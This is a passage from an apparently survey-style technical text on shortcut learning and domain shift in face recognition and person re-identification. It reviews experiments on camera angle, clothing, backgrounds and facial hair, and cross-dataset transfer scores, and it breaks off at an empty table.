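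Suppose similarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, centered at 0 for pairs of different people and 0.7 for pairs of the same person. A threshold of 0.475 gives a false match rate of about one in a million and a false non-match rate of 1.2%. Now suppose the model also responds to camera angle, which raises the similarity of different people seen from the same angle by 0.1 and lowers that of the same person seen from different angles by 0.1. At the same threshold, the false match rate for these pairs rises to about 87 in a million and the false non-match rate to 10.6%. In a database of 10,000 people, all photographed from the query's angle, the chance of at least one false match rises from 1% to about 58%. Real similarities don't follow exact bell curves, but thresholds for very low false match rates are always far out in the tail, where a small shift multiplies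 the error rate.

### Three causes of a fall in accuracy

Apart from differences in the test itself, such as a larger gallery, a fall in accuracy in a new domain can have three causes.

When a model relies on a shortcut, the image contains evidence about the person that the model can use, but a cue whose link with identity has changed outweighs it. The errors systematically favour strangers who share the query's camera, background or coat, and editing only that cue changes the ranking. The clearest test uses only feature values seen in training and changes only which ones occur together, as in the test with moons and stars described earlier.

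Information can also be missing from the image. If a face covers so few pixels that two people produce the same picture, no model can tell them apart, however many images it was trained on. In the notation above, $H(y \mid f(x)) \ge H(y \mid x)$ for every embedding $f$, since processing an image can't add information about who is in it. When this information is missing, accuracy should fall for models of every kind and for human examiners given the same pictures.

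The remaining possibility is that the model never learned to handle some kind of variation, such as the unfamiliar camera height described earlier. This is easily mistaken for a shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of small photographs and made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27%, even though the line's brightness had no link with the label.

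The same study shows that a fall in accuracy that looks like the result of unlearned variation can also involve a shortcut, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In a cats-and-dogs task, most training images had a blue tint and a minority a green one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test images were green. The paper's explanation is that the label was correlated with part of the difference between two colour channels, though nobody could see this in the pictures.

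Retraining on images from the new domain separates only some of these causes. If accuracy stays low, the images probably lack the necessary information. If it recovers, the model may have learned to handle new angles, or it may have replaced its old shortcuts with ones that work in the new domain. The causes also interact. When distance blurs a face or hides the shape of a body, the coat is most of what remains, and a model that relies on it may be making the best use of a poor image. It will tend to mistake strangers in similar coats for the person, as a model using a shortcut would. To show that a model used a shortcut in such a case, an experimenter has to establish that the image contained enough information about the person for the model to do better.

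## Controlled experiments with rendered and edited images

Surveillance recordings make it hard to isolate a shortcut because the angle, light, background and sharpness all change at once when a person walks from one camera to the next. Software can change these one at a time, either by rendering people from 3D models or by editing photographs.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) explains that a difference in error rates between groups of existing photographs may come from the algorithm or from correlations in the test data. For example, if the faces photographed from the side are also the worst lit, a comparison of side and front views partly measures the effect of lighting. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting angle and lighting separately.

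How much such an experiment reveals about shortcuts depends on how the conditions are distributed across people in the training images. If everyone appears equally often in every condition, the condition alone gives no clue to identity, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a shortcut. To create a shortcut, the experimenter has to show some people in one condition and other people in another. Clothing experiments do this almost automatically because outfits belong to particular people, but experiments with angle and light usually don't.

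### Camera angle in rendered pedestrians

In *Dissecting Person Re-identification from the Viewpoint of Viewpoint*, Sun and Zheng (2018) built PersonX, a set of 1,266 people modelled by hand in a game engine, with surface textures scanned from real people and objects. They rendered each person at 36 angles, 10° apart, against six backgrounds (three plain colours and three street scenes), for a total of 273,456 images. Each background stands for one camera, and most experiments use two backgrounds, with 410 people for training and the other 856 for testing.

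In a first check that PersonX behaves like real data, three re-ID methods ranked in much the same order on it as on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID, and lowering the resolution on one pair of street scenes reduced mAP by about 6 points.

They then removed angles from the training set. They divided the circle into left, front, right and back, with nine images of each person per camera in each quarter, and trained models on only one or two quarters. A smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, so they also trained control models on the same number of images, drawn either at random or from randomly chosen angles. The models with missing quarters did worse than both kinds of control, so the loss of whole sides lowered accuracy beyond the effect of having fewer images. Removing a continuous run of angles also did more harm than removing the same number scattered around the circle, presumably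 because a view at 40° can largely stand in for one at 50°.

Models trained on a single side view beat models trained on a single front or back view by up to 6 mAP points. Both groups had restricted training, so this gap doesn't measure the loss from restricting it. When models were trained on two opposite quarters of the viewing angles instead of one, the advantage of side views shrank to between 0.8 and 1.1 points. The advantage was 2.2 points on Market-1203, a Market-1501 subset of 8,569 images from two cameras with hand-labelled angles. Sun and Zheng suggest that models learn the general colour and cut of clothes from side views, but that with front and back views they also learn to rely on details such as prints and faces, which aren't visible from the side.

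When training covered all angles, the effects became small. With one correct image in the gallery, that image ranked first in 93.8% of searches when the query showed the person from exactly the left and in 91.7% when it showed the front, averaged over all angles of the correct image. Accuracy was highest when the query and the correct image had the same angle. In another test, the authors removed the nine correct images within 40° of the query's angle. On one pair of street scenes, mAP was then 96.6%, about 1 point lower than when they removed nine correct images at random. On the real photographs of Market-1203, removing the correct images with the most similar angles lowered mAP by about 3 points more than random removal did.

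The loss grows as the images get harder, and it was almost twice as large on low-resolution street scenes as on sharp versions of the same scenes. In the Market-1203 searches that the paper displays, when the correct images with similar angles are removed, many of the top results are strangers seen from the query's angle, including some whose clothes and bags have a different colour or style. An embedding that still encodes the angle would produce such errors. The paper doesn't count them, so their share of all errors is unknown.

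Two later studies trained on rendered people and tested on real ones. In *Less is More*, Xiang, You and colleagues (2021) used the game Grand Theft Auto V to make FineGPR, a dataset of about 2 million images of 1,150 people, with 36 camera angles, seven kinds of weather, seven times of day and nine scenes. They trained on three sets of 225,400 images, each using a different four angles. Rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 was 47.2%, 46.8% and 46.6%, and the largest gap on any of three real datasets was 2.7 points. In two of the sets the angles were 90° apart, so the images showed each person from all around. Together with the PersonX results, this suggests that training images need to show people from several sides, but that the exact angles don't matter much.

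*Taking a Closer Look at Synthesis* (Xiang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) left out whole conditions from an earlier and smaller dataset by the same group. Market-1501 was recorded in summer, and training on sunny and cloudy images alone raised mAP on it from 17.4% to 19.7%, with less than a third of the images. DukeMTMC-reID shows winter scenes, and training on fog and blizzards alone raised mAP on it from 15.1% to 17.8%. Matching the season thus added 2 to 3 points, but training on daylight images alone added 3.7 points on DukeMTMC-reID, and restricting weather, light and angle together lowered mAP there to 13.3%. Increasing the number of people from 100 to 800 had a far larger effect than any condition, raising mAP on Market-1501 from 4.8% to 17.4%.

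Both studies also rank the attributes by importance. Identity comes first in both, but second place goes to weather in the 2020 study and to angle in the 2021 study. The scores come from a separate model that estimates how closely a rendered image resembles a real dataset, as measured by a general-purpose image network. They therefore describe visual resemblance, not what a re-ID model relies on.

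PersonX, FineGPR and the 2020 dataset all show every person under every condition equally often. The small effects found with them mean that re-ID works fairly well across angles, weather and lighting when these are unrelated to identity in the training data, which is seldom the case with data from real cameras.

### Faces seen from one side only

In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017), Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues tied identity to angle. They generated 30 artificial faces from a statistical model of 3D head scans, turned them from one profile to the other, moved a light around them and placed each picture on 50 different background textures. They then trained two image networks, AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014), from scratch to name the 30 faces. Both networks are long out of date.

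Their first experiments left the same yaw angles out of training for every person. Yaw is the face's rotation to the left or right, with 0° for a frontal view and 90° for a profile. After training on yaws between −45° and 45°, AlexNet named 77.6% of faces correctly across the full range and VGG-16 85.9%, compared with 3% for guessing. If both were nearly perfect inside the training range, their accuracy outside it was only about 54% and 71%.

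When most training images were close to frontal, AlexNet's accuracy at extreme angles dropped sharply, although its overall accuracy fell only from 99.98% to 99.23%. The networks also differed in how many training angles they needed. With training images at only −45°, 0° and 45°, VGG-16 recognised every face at the angles in between, while AlexNet missed some.

Unfamiliar light did much less harm. Trained on frontal faces lit from only one side, AlexNet still reached 95.6% and VGG-16 93.7% when the test light came from both sides. The authors suspect that the networks rely mostly on edges, which change little as the light moves. They note that their renderer leaves out hard shadows and the shadows a face casts on itself, so real side light is probably harder.

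In the split test, half of the faces appeared in training only with yaws from −90° to 0°, and the other half only with yaws from 0° to 90°. The training set therefore contained every face and every angle, but not every combination of the two. The test set showed every face from both sides. A network that had learned how a head's appearance changes as it turns, regardless of whose head it is, could have used the second group to infer how the first would look from the other side.

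Neither network could do this to any useful extent. Recognition was only slightly better than when all 30 faces lacked the same half of the range. Heavier penalties on large weights, which discourage a network from memorising its training images, made little difference.

Knowing only which side a face is turned to narrows 30 candidates to 15, which lowers the best loss a network can reach without any other cue from ln 30 (3.40) to ln 15 (2.71). Training therefore rewards the network for linking the side with the person, and when a face is turned the other way, that link points to the wrong 15 people. This is the cleanest test of identity tied to angle because, like the test with moons and stars, it changes only which values occur together.

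The experiment still doesn't show how much of the failure the misleading link caused. A network that always chose among the 15 people shown from a given side in training would never have identified a face from its unseen side. It would therefore have done worse than a network trained with the same gap for everyone, but the networks tested did slightly better. Either the link was weak, or what the networks learned from the other group about head rotation made up for it. Counting how often they mistook a face for one of the 15 shown from that side in training would help to decide between these explanations, but Kortylewski and colleagues report only recognition rates.

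They repeated two experiments with photographs of 30 people from Multi-PIE, a database of people photographed with cameras and flashes at known positions. Training at three angles and training with light from one side both gave patterns very similar to those with rendered faces. They didn't repeat the split test and describe the work on photographs as a proof of concept. The networks also had to name people from their own training set, whereas practical face recognition compares people the network wasn't trained on. A repeat of the split test with modern face networks is hard to find, although the image generator is public.

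In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used a different experimental design to test three newer public face recognition networks trained on large collections of real photographs. They generated 600 artificial faces and changed one attribute of each at a time: yaw (up to 30° to either side), lighting direction, age or expression. They compared the resulting images in 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people.

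When a generator turns a head or ages a face, it may also change whose face it seems to be. Liang and colleagues therefore had nine people judge whether each pair of images showed the same person, and used their consensus as the correct answer. Without this check, a drop in similarity could mean that the edit had produced a different person and the recognition model was right. The researchers could then estimate how far each change moves two embeddings apart. They used the method mainly to compare demographic groups, and found higher error rates for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones. The design measures which changes affect a trained model's output, but not whether the effect comes from a correlation in the training data, because the researchers didn't control those data.

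### Changed and recoloured clothes

Clothing has larger effects. Wan, Wu and colleagues also used Grand Theft Auto V to render their dataset, VC-Clothes, for *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020). It has 19,060 images of 512 people, half of them for training, in four scenes with one camera each. Most people change outfits between cameras, but they always wear the same outfit on cameras 2 and 3. The table gives mAP, in percent, for a plain ResNet-50 and three specialised re-ID networks.

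| Model | Same outfit, cameras 2 and 3 | Different outfit, cameras 3 and 4 | Query from a new camera, outfit also in gallery | Query from a new camera, outfit not in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 32.4 | 28.8 | 19.5 |
| MDLA | 93.9 | 60.8 | 59.0 | 43.2 |
| PCB | 94.3 | 62.2 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| Part-aligned | 93.4 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 57.9 |

The first two columns differ by 26 to 42 points, but they compare different pairs of cameras as well as different clothes. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and still consider clothing the main cause. The last two columns make a fairer comparison, because the models, training images and gallery stay the same and both kinds of query come from a camera absent from training. They differ by 9 to 18 points, which probably still includes some effect of the camera, since the two kinds of query come from different scenes.

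The training experiments test for shortcuts more directly. A model trained only on cameras 2 and 3, where nobody changes clothes, reached 93.4% mAP on searches between those cameras but 43.1% on the full test with outfit changes. A model trained on all four cameras reached 92.4% and 82.9% on the same two tests. Training with outfit changes lowered mAP by 1 point where clothes stayed the same and raised it by almost 40 points where they could differ. Part of that gain must come from training on twice as many cameras and more images.

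A further experiment separates these explanations. The researchers started with models trained on cameras 3 and 4 and added the images from one more camera. When the extra camera showed people in a new outfit, all four models improved on searches between cameras 3 and 4, with PCB rising from 62.2% to 66.9% mAP. When it showed an outfit already in the training set, three of the four got worse, and PCB fell to 58.1%. Both additions supply an extra camera and more images, but the new outfit weakens the link between a person and their clothes, while the repeated outfit strengthens it. Duplicated images also made networks more dependent on a cue in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. Here the extra images were new pictures from another scene, so more varied backgrounds didn't make up for the lack of variety in clothes.

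Missing information alone can't explain why the re-ID model trained without outfit changes did poorly. It reached 43.1% mAP on VC-Clothes with the whole picture available, while a face recognition network that used only the faces reached 60.8%, even though about a fifth of the images have no detectable face.

*Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) edits real photographs instead. Its test set, Div-Market, has 24,732 images of 200 people from Market-1501, with clothing colours changed by a generative model so that the same person appears in several colours and different people share a colour. The compared models were trained only on ordinary Market-1501 images. PCB's rank-1 accuracy fell from 93.2% on the ordinary test to 15.7% on Div-Market, and its mAP fell from 81.7% to 1.7%. The best of the six standard methods fell from 94.4% to 19.7%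 rank-1.

These drops are too large to attribute to clothing alone. The two tests have different galleries, and Div-Market has over a hundred images per person, so a high mAP requires finding all of them, whatever the clothing colour. The generator may also have damaged the images. The paper doesn't include a control in which the generator redraws the clothes in their original colours.

The paper does include a simpler edit, converting pictures to greyscale, which keeps the people and the gallery the same. PCB's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 fell from 93.2% to 50.2% when all the pictures were grey, and to 13.6% when only the queries were. When everything is grey, the model loses colour as evidence and has to work with an unfamiliar kind of picture. When only the queries are grey, colour also makes every gallery image look different from the query, including those of the right person. The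 paper's own network, CASE-Net, trained on colour and grey copies of the same images and reached 81.6% with everything in grey and 80.4% with grey queries, so the grey pictures still held plenty of information.

CASE-Net also reached 56.2% rank-1 on Div-Market, so the recoloured images still contain enough evidence to find the right person in more than half of the searches. Its mAP was still low, at 13.5%. CASE-Net may have an advantage because it trains with an image generator that separates colour from shape, much like the one that produced the test images. On a second dataset, rendered from 3D body models, the standard methods trained without clothing changes reached only 19% to 27% rank-1 when people changed clothes, against 62% for CASE-Net. There is no matching test with unchanged clothes, so the size of the drop is unknown.

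### Replaced backgrounds

In *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, Tian, Yi and colleagues (2018) used a network that marks which pixels belong to the person, and made three altered copies of CUHK03 and Market-1501. The first replaces the background with a plain average colour, and the second with one of 100 random pictures from the internet. The third keeps the background and fills in the person with the average colour.

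The table gives rank-1 accuracy, in percent, for an ordinary re-ID network and for the authors' own network. The authors' network processes the head, upper body and lower body separately, and was trained with a random background behind half of its images.

| Background of the test images | Ordinary network, CUHK03 | Authors' network, CUHK03 | Ordinary network, Market-1501 | Authors' network, Market-1501 |
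|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2 | 92.5 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Plain colour | 77.2 | 91.7 | 71.1 | 80.5 |
| Random picture | 64.0 | 91.1 | 58.4 | 79.8 |

The ordinary network lost 8 to 10 points when every background was the same, and another 13 when the backgrounds were random. A plain background only removes a cue, while random backgrounds also make two pictures of the same person look different and occasionally give two strangers the same surroundings. The extra 13-point loss is what one would expect from a model that compares backgrounds. The proposed network lost less than 2 points in all, so the cut-out people were still recognisable.

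Another possible explanation is the odd edges left when a person is cut out of one picture and pasted into another. The paper's network was trained on images with such edges, and the ordinary one wasn't. Giving the query and the correct image the same random background would help test this, because a model that compares backgrounds should then recover its accuracy, while one impaired only by the edges shouldn't. The paper doesn't report such a test.

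When the person in each picture was filled in, the ordinary network still ranked the right person first in about 5% of searches, well above chance. A network trained on such pictures reached 37.1% on CUHK03, and even 25.9% on unaltered photographs. Tian and colleagues conclude that pictures of the same person tend to have similar backgrounds, and that networks can learn from these backgrounds. Their figures probably overstate the background's role, since filling in a person leaves the body's outline visible, which reveals build, posture and sometimes a bag.

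Replacing the background in all the training images made the ordinary network about equally accurate on all kinds of background, but lowered its scores on unaltered tests by 2 to 3 points. Replacing it in only half of them raised rank-1 accuracy on the ordinary Market-1501 test, from 75.6% to 79.5% for the main part of the paper's own network. Editing some of the backgrounds therefore works better than editing all of them, at least when the test images come from the same cameras as the training images.

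Cutting people out of their backgrounds is an imperfect edit. In *Mask Guided Contrastive Attention* (2018), re-ID was slightly worse on pictures with the background removed than on the originals. The loss of background cues could explain this, but so could masks that cut off a foot or a bag. *SBSGAN* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a generator that fades out backgrounds gradually instead of cutting along a hard edge. More recently, *Background Matters Too* (Huang, Azfar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to represent the person and the background separately and penalises it when the two representations are similar. The existence of such methods doesn't show how strongly current re-ID models depend on backgrounds, and the drops that Tian and colleagues measured apply to a network from before 2018.

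### Hair, beards and brightness in face images

Face recognition should be less exposed to some of these cues. Most systems crop the picture to the face before computing an embedding, which removes most of the background. Their training sets also tend to show the same person with different hairstyles on different days. *Head Similarity* (2026) treats the resulting insensitivity as a drawback for comparing whole heads, including hair. It finds that ordinary face recognition models do this badly because their training suppresses differences in hairstyle and makeup between pictures of one person.

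The suppression is incomplete, at least for beards. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) measures the area of facial hair in existing photographs. Similarity scores fell as the difference in area grew, whether the two photographs showed the same person or different people. At a fixed threshold, the worst combination of facial hairstyles had a false match rate nearly 10 times that of the best among African-American men, and nearly 25 times among white men. A threshold that varied with the amount of facial hair brought both ratios below 2. The earlier arithmetic predicts this pattern for a cue that raises the similarity of strangers who share it. But the photographs were not edited, so men with similar beards may also be alike in age or have been photographed in similar ways.

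The evidence on brightness has the same limitation, because *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) sorts existing photographs by the average brightness of the facial skin. False non-matches were more common when two pictures of one person differed greatly in exposure, and also when both were too dark or both too bright. The first result could mean that the embedding encodes brightness. The second suggests missing information, since two underexposed pictures are similar in brightness but show little of the face.

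Editing the photographs should separate these explanations, but the editing tools can also cause problems. Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*, used image generators to change 26 attributes of 300 people, including hair colour, hairstyle, facial hair, age and expression. They then compared the edited images with the original photographs using ArcFace and AdaFace, two widely used face recognition models. Editing could greatly increase the false non-match rate, even with generators designed to preserve identity.

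As a control, the study had the generator redraw the picture without asking it to change anything. Any errors in this condition come from the generator, so only the increase beyond them can come from the edited attribute. The study's own editing methods preserved identity much better than existing tools that made the same edits. One of these methods confines a change to a marked region, such as the hair, and uses a depth map to keep the shape of the face. Since the requested edits were the same, much of the error in such experiments comes from unintended changes to the face. A high error rate after a change of hair colour therefore isn't by itself evidence that the recognition model relies on hair colour.

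### From a controlled effect to errors in use

A well-controlled edit can prove that a cue changes the ranking or the decision. How many errors the cue causes in practice also depends on how often it changes there, which no rendered dataset can supply. PCB's rank-1 on VC-Clothes was 94.7% when people kept their clothes and 62.0% when they changed them. If a share $q$ of the people in a search have changed, and everything else stays the same, average rank-1 is

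$$94.7 - 32.7\,q.$$

The score is 93.1% when 5% of people wear new clothes, a loss that might escape notice, and about 78% when half of them do. The model and its reliance on clothing are the same in both cases.

The edits can also be stronger or weaker than real changes. Random internet backgrounds probably vary more than those in one camera network, so the 20-point losses from swapping them in are likely too high for most installations. Sun and Zheng deliberately made PersonX easy apart from the angle, with sharp, well-lit images, and their low-resolution tests suggest that its 1-point loss is too low for ordinary surveillance footage. It is also hard to predict the effect of combined changes from the effects of single ones.

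The available comparisons suggest that the slightly unreal look of rendered people may be no greater obstacle than a change from one real dataset to another. A model that Xiang and colleagues trained on all of the rendered dataset FineGPR ranked the right person first in 50.5% of searches on Market-1501. A model trained on the real photographs of MSMT17 did so in 50.2%, and one trained on Market-1501 itself in 92.7%. When Wan and colleagues tested on 28 volunteers in changed clothes, a model trained on the rendered dataset VC-Clothes ranked the right person first in 5.2% of searches, and one trained on the real photographs of Market-1501 did so in only 8.2%.

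## Cross-dataset tests of person re-identification

When a re-ID model moves to a new site, the cameras, backgrounds, light and clothing all change at once. Researchers imitate this by training a model on one public dataset and testing it on another. These tests use real photographs and measure the full drop in accuracy from such a move, which experiments with edited images can't do. But so many things change together that it is hard to tell from the size of the drop what caused it.

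### Direct transfer and its yardstick

A direct-transfer score is not very informative by itself, because some datasets are harder than others for every model. Researchers usually compare it with the score of a target-trained model, a second copy trained on the new dataset's own training images and evaluated on the same test. The gap is the difference between the two scores.

*Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (2026) reports results for MUVA, a model built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. When trained on Market-1501, MUVA reaches 88.2% mAP on that dataset but only 27.6% on MSMT17, a difference of 61 points. Of these, 16 points reflect a harder dataset, since a copy trained on MSMT17 reaches only 72.2% on MSMT17 itself. The cross-dataset gap is therefore 45 points.

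In the opposite direction, comparing the model's score with its score on the dataset it was trained on hides most of the loss. The copy trained on MSMT17 drops 13 points, from 72.2% on MSMT17 to 59.5% on Market-1501. But a model trained on Market-1501 scores 88.2% on that dataset, 29 points more than the MSMT17 copy.

### Scores for the main pairs

The table gives the scores for eleven pairs of datasets, in percent. The MUVA paper has no target-trained score for CUHK03, so the rows tested on CUHK03 use another CLIP-based model, the baseline in *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (Li and Gong, 2026). "Share kept" is the transfer mAP divided by the target-trained mAP.

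| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Transfer mAP | Target-trained mAP | Share kept | Transfer rank-1 | Target-trained rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC-reID | MUVA | 52.0 | 80.1 | 65 | 72.1 | 89.9 |
| MSMT17 | DukeMTMC-reID | MUVA | 62.0 | 80.1 | 77 | 77.8 | 89.9 |
| CUHK03 | DukeMTMC-reID | MUVA | 45.6 | 80.1 | 57 | 66.7 | 89.9 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | Market-1501 | MUVA | 51.4 | 88.2 | 58 | 78.3 | 94.9 |
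| MSMT17 | Market-1501 | MUVA | 59.5 | 88.2 | 67 | 82.7 | 94.9 |
| CUHK03 | Market-1501 | Baseline, Li and Gong | 51.8 | 87.5 | 59 | 75.3 | 94.7 |
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | MUVA | 27.6 | 72.2 | 38 | 56.8 | 89.0 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | MSMT17 | MUVA | 26.8 | 72.2 | 37 | 55.7 | 89.0 |
| CUHK03 | MSMT17 | Baseline, Li and Gong | 23.7 | 69.7 | 34 | 54.4 | 87.7 |
| Market-1501 | CUHK03 | Baseline, Li and Gong | 36.9 | 69.0 | 53 | 37.1 | 72.8 |
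| MSMT17 | CUHK03 | Baseline, Li and Gong | 35.0 | 69.0 | 51 | 36.5 | 72.8 |

The test dataset affects performance more than the training dataset does. On MSMT17, models trained on any of the other three datasets reach only 34% to 38% of the mAP of a model trained on MSMT17 itself, even though CUHK03 has two cameras and DukeMTMC-reID has eight. Training on MSMT17, the largest and most varied of the four, gives the best results on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID, but on CUHK03 it does no better than training on Market-1501.

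Rank-1 drops less than mAP in most rows. MUVA's gap between MSMT17 and Market-1501 is 12 points in rank-1 and 29 in mAP. It still ranks a correct image first for most queries, but many of the other correct images fall lower in the list. Camera bias would produce this pattern, because correct images from cameras similar to the query's would stay near the top. Difficulty with unfamiliar angles would also produce it.

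### How far the gap has closed

Early cross-dataset results were very poor. In *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported that a model trained on CUHK03 ranked the right person first in 2.0% of searches on PRID, a small street dataset with two cameras. Zhang and colleagues tested DG-Net and ISGAN, two networks trained with the help of an image generator that are very accurate within Market-1501. When trained on Market-1501 and tested on GRID, DG-Net had a rank-1 accuracy of 18.7% and ISGAN 27.8%.

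Newer methods do much better on both test sets. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a 2024 method called ReNorm reaches 73.9% rank-1 on PRID and 59.4% on GRID, although it trains on four datasets at once. Transfer from Market-1501 to MSMT17 has also improved, from 7.0% mAP for QAConv, a 2020 method, to 27.6% for MUVA, according to the MUVA paper.

#### What pretraining contributed

A good part of this rise seems to come from pretraining on large image collections. In *DART³*, Bhattacharya, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP-ReID, which fine-tunes CLIP on re-ID data and has no special mechanism for new domains. Trained on Market-1501, it reached 23.2% mAP on MSMT17. Several specialised methods from 2023 to 2025 score between 18% and 22% on the same pair of datasets.

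Pretraining alone doesn't produce a re-ID model. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) tested eleven models on nine datasets. CLIP without re-ID training scored at most 2.7% mAP, and DINOv2, a general vision model trained on images without text, scored at most 4.7%. CLIP-ReID, fine-tuned on MSMT17, reached 50.6% on Market-1501 and 58.3% on DukeMTMC-reID, close to the 50.3% and 57.0% that Bhattacharya and colleagues measured.

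On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the order reversed. SigLIP2, another general image-and-text model, scored about twice as high as CLIP-ReID, which reached 7.9%. Balasubramanian suspects that SigLIP2 had already seen pictures of the same celebrities during pretraining. If so, the dataset wasn't an unseen domain for it. The same problem could affect any test of a web-trained model on pictures from the web, but it is less likely with surveillance footage that never circulated widely.

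Pretraining on images of people helps only in some transfer directions. *SapiensID* (2025) compares models pretrained on LU4M, about four million unlabelled images of people. One of them, SOLIDER, reached 73.2% mAP on Market-1501 after fine-tuning on MSMT17, against 94.0% when trained on Market-1501 itself, a gap of 21 points compared with MUVA's 29. From Market-1501 to MSMT17, SOLIDER reached 22.8% against 78.0%, a gap of 55 points compared with MUVA's 45. SOLIDER's score on MSMT17 was therefore very high when it was trained on that dataset, but ordinary when it was trained on Market-1501.

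The fine-tuning data also strongly affect performance on other datasets. HAP, another network pretrained on LU4M, scored 57.1% mAP on Market-1501 after fine-tuning on MSMT17, 50.1% after fine-tuning on PRCC and 27.3% after fine-tuning on LTCC. The last two are clothes-changing datasets. The pretraining was identical, so the 30-point spread comes from fine-tuning, a much smaller stage of training.

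Generated images can replace real ones surprisingly well as training data. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) trains a model on GenePerson, a set of artificial people in varied scenes, and reports 57.0% mAP on Market-1501 and 56.1% on DukeMTMC-reID. These scores are about as high as those of CLIP-ReID trained on real photographs from MSMT17, although the models differ.

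#### The best recent scores

Progress on CUHK03 has slowed. *DiffReID* (2026) reports 50.7% mAP after training on three other datasets, while ReNorm reached 51.9% in 2024 with a different and larger mix of training images. On MSMT17, the highest transfer score without re-ranking in these comparisons is MUVA's 34.5%, also with three training datasets. DiffReID reaches 79.0% when trained on MSMT17 itself.

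Re-ranking raises all of these numbers. It sorts the results a second time by comparing images' neighbours in the gallery, since two pictures of one person should have similar neighbours. It needs no labels, but it uses images from the new domain, so a fair comparison applies it to the target-trained model too. Li and Gong combine it with a vision-language model that judges pairs of pictures. Their best transfer scores are 83.8% mAP on Market-1501, 60.0% on CUHK03 and 49.8% on MSMT17. With the same kind of re-ranking, their target-trained models reach 94.4%, 90.5% and 84.6%. The remaining gap is about 11 points on Market-1501 and 30 to 35 on the other two.

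A test from November 2026 used CHIRLA, a dataset of 22 people recorded by seven cameras in an office. According to *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, developers have released no re-ID model trained on it. When query and gallery images came from the same session, the SapiensID model ranked the right person first in 61.3% of searches across cameras and in 65.5% of searches for people who reappeared. Re-sorting the top candidates with a vision-language model raised these figures to 76.1% and 77.4%. Nobody has published a score for a model trained on CHIRLA, so these results can't show how much accuracy SapiensID loses by training on other data. They do show that a recent model can still make frequent errors among 22 people recorded in a single session.

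### Training on several datasets

When Zhang and colleagues trained DG-Net and ISGAN on several datasets together, both did even worse on GRID than after training on Market-1501 alone, although training on more places should weaken cues that work in only one of them. One possible reason, set out earlier, is that mixing datasets rewards a network for recognising the dataset.

Researchers now test this setting with three standard protocols, which Lee and colleagues describe:

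- Protocol 1 trains on all images of Market-1501, CUHK02, CUHK03 and CUHK-SYSU, and tests on four small datasets: PRID, GRID, VIPeR and i-LIDS.
- Protocol 2 takes Market-1501, MSMT17, CUHK03 and CUHK-SYSU, holds one out for testing and trains on the training images of the other three. CUHK-SYSU never serves as the test, because it has a single camera view and so allows no search across cameras.
- Protocol 3 is the same, except that the model also trains on the images that the three source datasets normally reserve for testing.

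The survey leaves out DukeMTMC-reID, which has been withdrawn. Other papers still use it, including the MUVA paper, which holds out one of Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID, MSMT17 and CUHK03. Multi-source scores from different papers therefore often come from models trained on different data.

MUVA performs better in every test when trained on more datasets. Training on three datasets instead of MSMT17 alone raises mAP from 59.5% to 66.7% on Market-1501, from 62.0% to 63.8% on DukeMTMC-reID and from 40.2% to 48.6% on CUHK03. On MSMT17, mAP rises from 27.6% with training on Market-1501 alone to 34.5% with three datasets.

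As in the older result, adding training datasets can still lower scores on a dataset not used in training. Li and Gong's baseline reached 24.7% mAP on MSMT17 when trained on Market-1501 alone, but 21.9% when CUHK03 and CUHK-SYSU were added. The same kind of mixture raised its scores on Market-1501 and CUHK03. According to the MUVA paper, the score of IGMG, a 2024 method, on DukeMTMC-reID fell from 61.6% to 57.7% when Market-1501 and CUHK03 were added to MSMT17 for training.

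One difference between MUVA's mixture and Li and Gong's is CUHK-SYSU. This dataset lacks several camera views, so it doesn't train the model to match a person across cameras, and the training loss doesn't penalise camera cues in it. This might explain the drop on MSMT17, where cameras vary most, but nobody has tested it by leaving CUHK-SYSU out of that baseline's training. It can't explain IGMG's drop, which occurred without CUHK-SYSU.

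Protocol 3 adds more people from the same source cameras used in Protocol 2. ReNorm's mAP rose from 43.6% under Protocol 2 to 51.9% under Protocol 3 on CUHK03, from 72.7% to 77.4% on Market-1501 and from 25.6% to 27.8% on MSMT17. Under the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, more data from the same cameras could make a model more dependent on them. If that happened here, the benefit of seeing more people outweighed it.

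### New cameras at a familiar site

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran a narrower test, training models on some of a dataset's cameras and testing them on the others. In MSMT17, all 15 cameras stood on one campus and recorded on the same four days within a month, so the camera changes but the place and period don't.

Fewer cameras also mean fewer training images, so the comparison model needs a similar amount of training data. For the main experiment, the authors trained one CLIP-ReID model on 8,245 images of 998 people from five cameras and another on 7,937 images of 934 people from all 15. On the ten cameras missing from its training data, the first model reached 42.1% mAP, while the second reached 53.0%. Unfamiliar cameras thus lowered mAP by about 11 points when the amount of data was nearly equal.

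| Dataset | Training cameras | Unseen test cameras | mAP, trained without the test cameras | mAP, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
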